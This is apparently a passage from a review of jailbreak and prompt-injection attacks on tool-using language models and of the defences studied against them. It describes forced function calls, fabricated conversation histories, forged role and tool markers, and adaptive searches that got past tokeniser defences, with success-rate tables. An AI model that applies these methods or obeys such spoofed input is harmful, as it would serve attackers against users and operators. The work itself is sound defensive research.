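To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers raised it to its level for the matching chat request. This stopped 13 to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma-3-27B, which had made few before the change. In most of these cases the model made no call. Only 3 to 9% of the unsafe calls became safe ones, and at least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than whether the call is safe.

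In some models, the "refusal direction" may also partly represent something other than refusal. When Gupta and colleagues removed it, Mistral-7B, Command R 7B and Llama-3.1-70B refused fewer harmful chat requests, as expected, but Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B refused more.

Gupta and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tools themselves weakened the signal, because their prompts for models with tools were also worded differently. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the tools contribute. It reports that models with tools still hold substantial information about whether a request is harmful, but apply a different threshold when turning that information into a refusal. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. On this account, models still detect the harm in a function call but are less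 likely to refuse.

Tests by Nawal and colleagues also show that a request's harmfulness affects whether models call a tool. The researchers split harmful requests into a topic, an action and a level of detail, then replaced one part at a time with something neutral. Replacing the action changed the rate of calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the level of detail. The action also mattered most in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing the action also changes a request's vocabulary and meaning, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of harm, but the models clearly weren't calling the tool for every request.

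The most direct test of the training explanation is to train a model on written refusals and see whether its function calls change. Nawal and colleagues did this with 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers, none of which contained a function call. The rate of calls for new harmful requests fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. All three models still called the tool for at least 94% of harmless requests.

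Safety training on text can therefore carry over to function calls, so the two aren't strictly separate. But it carried over incompletely, and the results in the other four models were hard to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fewer harmless ones, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with the same settings, so better settings might have avoided some of these failures.

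The experiment also didn't include training on function calls. If the gap exists because companies have done too little of this training, adding examples of declined calls should close more of it than adding the same number of written refusals. Nawal and colleagues recommend testing each kind of example alone and both together, with equal amounts of training.

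## Which defences work, and how far?

Some defences against these attacks do very well in tests. In 2024, a one-sentence warning completely stopped a function-call jailbreak on three models. In 2026, a detector caught more than 99% of role-spoofing attacks without a false alarm. Results like these usually overstate the protection, because most researchers test a defence against an attack they finished before adding the defence. A real attacker who fails can change the attack and try again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues make this argument in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2026). They used stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, to get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

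An adaptive test lets the attacker search for a new version of the attack while the defence is in place. When Zhan and colleagues tested a defence in the tokeniser this way, it lost most of its benefit. The figures for warnings and detectors come from tests in which the attacks adapted little or not at all.

### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence is a note that asks the model to be careful. In 2024, Wu and colleagues used one against their own forced-call attack. The note told the model to return an apology as the argument if the function was harmful, and they put it at the end of either the user's message or the function's description. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

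| Model | No note | Note in the user's message | Note in the function description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 0% | 0% |

The note requires no training and doesn't restrict what developers can build. Its position made a big difference on GPT-4o, possibly because OpenAI puts function definitions in the system message, where instructions take priority over the user's. It made no such difference on GPT-4. The test used only 50 requests, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

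In this attack, an API client writes both the message and the function description and wouldn't add a warning to either, so the provider would have to attach one automatically to every function that a client registers. An attacker who knew about the warning could then write a description that counteracts it. Wu and colleagues didn't try this. They tested one handwritten function and expected attackers to develop variants that outpace their defences.

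By 2026, general precautions were much less effective against a newer attack. Liu and colleagues tested several precautions on Claude Sonnet 4.5 against their own attack, which combines function calls with a fabricated history. They compared this attack with two jailbreaks that use ordinary messages: TVD-Single, which sends a single request, and CC-BOS, which searches for effective prompts in classical Chinese.

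| Defence | Function calls and fabricated history | TVD-Single | CC-BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Limit on the reply's length | 96% | 64% | 82% |
| Less random choice of tokens | 92% | 76% | 88% |
| Safety check | 96% | 56% | 86% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 82% | 50% | 56% |
| Combination | 78% | 40% | 44% |

The reminder was the most effective single measure against all three attacks. Even against the combination, the function-call attack had a 78% success rate, and the average number of tries it needed rose only from 1.4 to 3.5.

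### FCGuard

Liu and colleagues then wrote FCGuard, a warning specifically for function calls. A filter that reads only the user's message can miss a request that the attacker has spread over function descriptions, arguments and earlier messages. FCGuard instructs the model to examine the conversation history, tool definitions and tool outputs together, and to refuse forbidden requests disguised as simulations, diagnostics or authorised tasks.

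FCGuard is text added to the system prompt, and the model under attack does all the checking. The table gives attack success rates on the 50 requests in SafeBench-Tiny, without and with FCGuard.

| Model | Function calls and fabricated history | The 2024 attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% → 0% | 48% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% → 0% | 26% → 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% → 20% | 84% → 4% |
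| GPT-4o | 100% → 84% | 90% → 80% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% → 86% | 88% → 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% → 92% | 98% → 44% |

FCGuard stopped both attacks completely on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two models that already resisted the 2024 attack best. The prompt may mainly help a model apply safety training it already has. Gemini-3-Flash is an exception, since it was nearly as vulnerable to the 2024 attack as Qwen3-Max but improved far more with FCGuard.

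The GPT-4o results are surprising given those of Wu and colleagues. Their short note reduced the 2024 attack's success on that model to 0%, but FCGuard, a more thorough warning, left it at 80%. The studies used different requests and judges, which probably can't account for such a large gap. The position of the warning may explain part of it. The wording may too, because a model in a forced call can't refuse in an ordinary reply. The 2024 note told the model to refuse by writing an apology in the argument, whereas FCGuard gives only a general instruction to decline. If this difference is the reason, adding the same detail to FCGuard should make it work much better on GPT-4o.

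Liu and colleagues describe FCGuard as a prototype. They ran the same attacks with and without it, and acknowledge its resistance to adaptive attacks is an open question. They also caution that stricter inspection can make a model less useful for harmless requests. They recommend combining inspection with enforcement outside the model, so that the defence doesn't depend on the judgement of the model under attack.

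An outside filter would have to check function schemas, arguments and history together. Even then, it could miss disguised requests that the main model can interpret, as Wu and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

### Keeping forged markers out of the stream

People who run open models themselves can stop an attacker from producing reserved tokens. Hugging Face's tokenisers have an option that encodes any marker in the text as ordinary tokens. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, this greatly weakened forged templates on three of four model families but made little difference on Qwen3-8B.

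The option affects only tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Many configurations add the markers for tool calls and tool results to the vocabulary without declaring them special, so the option leaves them intact and gives no error. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokeniser configurations. The option missed at least one marker for tools or reasoning in 33 of those configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 models.

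A marker counted only if an attacker could get its token into the stream by typing it in a message. The affected configurations had between 1 and 19 such markers, with a median of 4. They include those of Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Llama-3.1 or gpt-oss. The gap in tool markers matters because an agent reads most of its untrusted text in tool results. It is less serious than a gap in role markers, though, because blocks forged from tool markers alone were much weaker attacks.

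Zhan and colleagues offer a replacement that also covers the tool markers. Their encoder processes trusted and untrusted text separately and doesn't recognise markers in the untrusted part. It needs no training, but the software must track which text is untrusted.

The replacement seems to have almost no effect on ordinary use. It produced the same tokens as the normal tokeniser for all 562 harmless tool outputs that Zhan and colleagues checked. Agents completed 69.0% of harmless tasks with the defence and 64.9% without it, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, so the identical tokens are better evidence that the defence is harmless. The encoder changes text that quotes markers, such as a guide to chat templates, but the model can still read it.

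The defence did much worse in the adaptive test. Zhan and colleagues first tried six preselected variants of the forged markers. They then searched 115 to 133 candidates for each model, picked the best on one set of cases and tested it on another. None of the candidates contained a reserved token, so the defence had nothing to remove.

| Model | No defence | Defence, six fixed variants | Defence, after the search |
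|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

The defence appeared to lower the attack's success on Llama-3.1 by 45 points against the fixed variants, but the reduction was only 6 points after the search. The search worked because some ordinary text affects the model in much the same way as the missing marker.

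Finding that text took roughly 13,000 to 15,000 short trials per model, which is a modest amount of computing for someone with their own copy of an open model. The text also worked on new cases. The search would be harder for attackers who can test only on someone else's live system, because they would have to make thousands of suspicious requests.

Developers should still encode untrusted markers as ordinary text, since doing so adds almost no overhead and weakens attacks that only copy the template. But it can't be the main defence, because Edelman and colleagues fooled several hosted models without producing any reserved tokens.

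### Training models to respect roles

According to Edelman and colleagues, developers of modern agents adopted instruction-hierarchy training to stop simple injections. Role spoofing gets around this training by making a tool result look like a user's message, so a model that has learned to put the user first obeys the attacker. Following the hierarchy more strictly doesn't help unless the model also gets better at recognising where a message came from. Hierarchy training also offers little protection against an API client whose harmful request doesn't conflict with any earlier instruction.

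StruQ and SecAlign (both 2025) try to make the source of each instruction clearer to a model by training it to ignore instructions that appear inside data. Zhan and colleagues suggest running their comparison of reserved and ordinary tokens on models trained this way. The comparison would show whether the training stops a model from treating a forged marker as authoritative or only teaches it to distrust familiar signs of an attack.

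Other proposals change how the model receives its input. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2025) adds a signal to every token to identify its role. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models often infer roles from the type of task or from how close the text is to the start. It uses gaps in the position numbers to mark where messages begin and end. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) gives each role its own stream.

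These designs have an advantage over markers in the text because software assigns the signal and an attacker can't type it. The model still has to learn to rely on the signal, and could keep using writing style instead. Edelman and colleagues note that these designs were reported to resist injection better but weren't tested against forged markers. Application developers also can't add such features to a model they rent through an API.

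A company can also train its model on examples of the attacks. When Edelman and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-27B, training against either misleading content or fake markers gave the model little or no protection against the other.

The experiment didn't train on both kinds at once, which is the obvious next step. It also measured only whether the model could name the speaker, and a model that answers correctly might still obey the wrong person during a task. Edelman and colleagues accept that future models might resist role spoofing entirely if trained on enough examples, but they consider this solution brittle because the model may learn to handle the examples without learning the rule that only genuine markers count.

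To defend against jailbreaks through function arguments, Wu and colleagues proposed giving function calls as much safety training as conversation, which would make the model itself safer whatever settings the client chose. They didn't test the idea, and warned that it would require new training examples and might make models less accurate at calling functions. Later experiments by Nawal and colleagues support both the proposal and the warning. Training on written refusals reduced harmful calls in some small models and damaged normal tool use in others.

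### Detecting a forged speaker

The software that runs a model always has a record of each message's true source, even if the model misidentifies it. Edelman and colleagues used this to build a detector. If the software can determine which source the model attributes a message to, it can raise an alarm whenever that attribution is wrong.

In the first defence tested, the user quoted part of an earlier message and asked the model whether the user had sent it. Across 1,000 injected conversations, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B misattributed part of the tool result every time, which exposed the attack. They made no mistakes in 1,000 clean conversations.

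This method requires a lot of extra computation and is easy to manipulate. When the researchers added a sentence to the tool result telling the model how to answer questions about sources, detection fell from a perfect score to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

Their second method reads the model's internal activations with probes, as Ye and colleagues had done. They trained the probes on conversations in the model's own chat format, with messages made of random tokens. Because the content was meaningless, the probes could learn only how the model represents the role that the real markers indicate. The software flags a whole tool result if a probe detects that the model is treating any token in it as though it came from another role, so an attacker can't hide a forged message by surrounding it with harmless text.

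The added sentence that defeated direct questioning didn't affect the probes, which still caught every injection on both models. In a broader test with about 2,150 clean conversations and several thousand injected ones for each model, the probes caught more than 99% of injections with no false positives. The researchers left out injections that had failed in all eight attempts to fool the model, since those did no harm.

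The probes also did better than classifiers trained directly on examples of injections. They did better than probes based on the earlier method of Ye and colleagues too, even though Edelman and colleagues chose the best of more than 100 versions of those earlier probes for each model.

Finding no false positives in 2,150 conversations is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a rate of about one in 700. At that rate, a service with 10,000 conversations a day would wrongly interrupt about 14 of them. The rate could also be higher for agents that often read chat logs or support tickets, because their tool results can legitimately contain messages between a user and an assistant.

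Edelman and colleagues don't report an attack designed to fool the probes. Such an attack may be difficult, because role spoofing works by making the model misidentify who is speaking, and the probe detects that error. But the probe only approximately measures how the model identifies the speaker. An attacker with a copy of the model could search for text that misleads the model without raising the probe's score, and we don't know how often that search would succeed.

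Probes also have a narrower purpose than their success rate might suggest, because they are meant to detect a forged speaker in a tool result. They can't detect an injection that persuades the model to obey text it knows came from a web page, or a jailbreak that a user types openly. Only someone with access to the model's activations can run a probe, so an application developer has to rely on the provider.

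At least one major provider now uses probes. Edelman and colleagues cite Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which discusses linear probes that detect and flag injected instructions. Role probes instead detect when a model mistakes who is speaking. Edelman and colleagues attacked Opus 5 successfully, but it isn't clear whether Anthropic's probes were running at the time, so we can't judge from those attacks how well the probes work.

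### Limiting what an attack can reach

The defences above depend on a model or a classifier recognising something suspicious. Application designers can instead remove the attacker's access to an input, or limit the harm a deceived model can do.

Developers can start by defining the function schemas on their own server. For example, a bank has no reason to let customers register functions, so its software can attach the same definitions to every request and accept only text from the customer. It can also store the conversation history on the server, so that customers can't insert fake assistant messages.

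This protection doesn't weaken when an attacker rewords the attack, but a customer can still paste a fake definition into a message, and a publisher of third-party tools can still write a misleading description. Model providers can't use the same approach against their API clients, because the feature exists to let clients define functions. Developers still need the partial defences against extraction, or a system prompt with nothing secret in it, to deal with pasted definitions written to extract the system prompt.

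Providers could stop offering forced calls. In 2024, Wu and colleagues found that their attack succeeded less than half as often on each of the three models they tested when the model was free to decline the call. Without forced calls, honest developers would have to write more precise prompts to make sure that the model calls a function when it should. This defence probably helps less now, because the 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded on nearly every request without forcing a call.

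The most ambitious proposal for protecting agents that read untrusted text is to prevent that text from determining their actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Zhan and colleagues summarise it as isolating untrusted data from control flow, the order in which a program carries out its steps.

A simplified example shows how this kind of separation can help. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to pay the invoice in her latest email. Before opening the email, the software fixes the steps: read the email, extract the amount and account number, ask the customer to confirm, and make the payment. The email also contains a forged message, supposedly from the customer, asking the assistant to forward her bank statements. Even if the model that reads the email treats this message as genuine, the software won't forward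 the statements because the plan has no step for doing so.

Separation limits which actions an attacker can cause, but the attacker can still put a false account number in the invoice, because the plan has to take that value from the email. The software therefore also needs to check the values, for example by allowing payments only to accounts the customer has approved.

This defence makes the agent less flexible. Software can plan ahead for a request with a few possible outcomes, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email gives a time and place, and otherwise saving a note. The attacker can then choose only between two harmless actions. But if the customer asks the assistant to do whatever her accountant's email requests, the software can't know the steps until something has read the email. An agent that must handle such requests has to give untrusted text some influence over its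 actions.

An adaptive attacker gains little by rewording an injection against this design, because its protection doesn't depend on the model detecting the injection. The attacker would need to find a mistake in the software instead. Edelman and colleagues found such a mistake in the default software for running AgentDojo, which was itself open to injection. For more than 60% of the pairs of user and attacker tasks, they could have made the attack succeed before the agent did anything. They left these attacks out of their results.

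No single defence covers both a malicious API client and a malicious web page. The table shows which attacks each one addresses.

| Defence | Attacks it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety note in the function description | Harmful text requested through a forced call | Descriptions written to counteract the note |
| FCGuard | Harmful requests spread over functions, arguments and history | The same attacks on models that follow the warning poorly, such as GPT-4o |
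| Encoding markers as ordinary text | Forged role markers in tool results, and forged tool markers if the encoder covers them | Imitated markers, and substitutes that an attacker finds by searching |
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Lower-ranking text that openly contradicts higher-ranking instructions | Text that the model attributes to the wrong role, and jailbreaks that contradict no instruction |
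| Training against imitated content or markers | The kind of imitation in the training data | The other kind |
| Role probes | Role spoofing in tool results | Injections that don't impersonate anyone, and jailbreaks by users |
| Schemas and history kept on the server | Malicious functions, enforced schemas and invented history from users | Pasted definitions, third-party tools and injected web pages |
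| No forced calls | Attacks that work only when the model can't decline the call | Attacks that persuade the model to make the call |
| Separating untrusted data from control flow | Injections that try to add or change an agent's actions | False values in the data, and jailbreaks by users |
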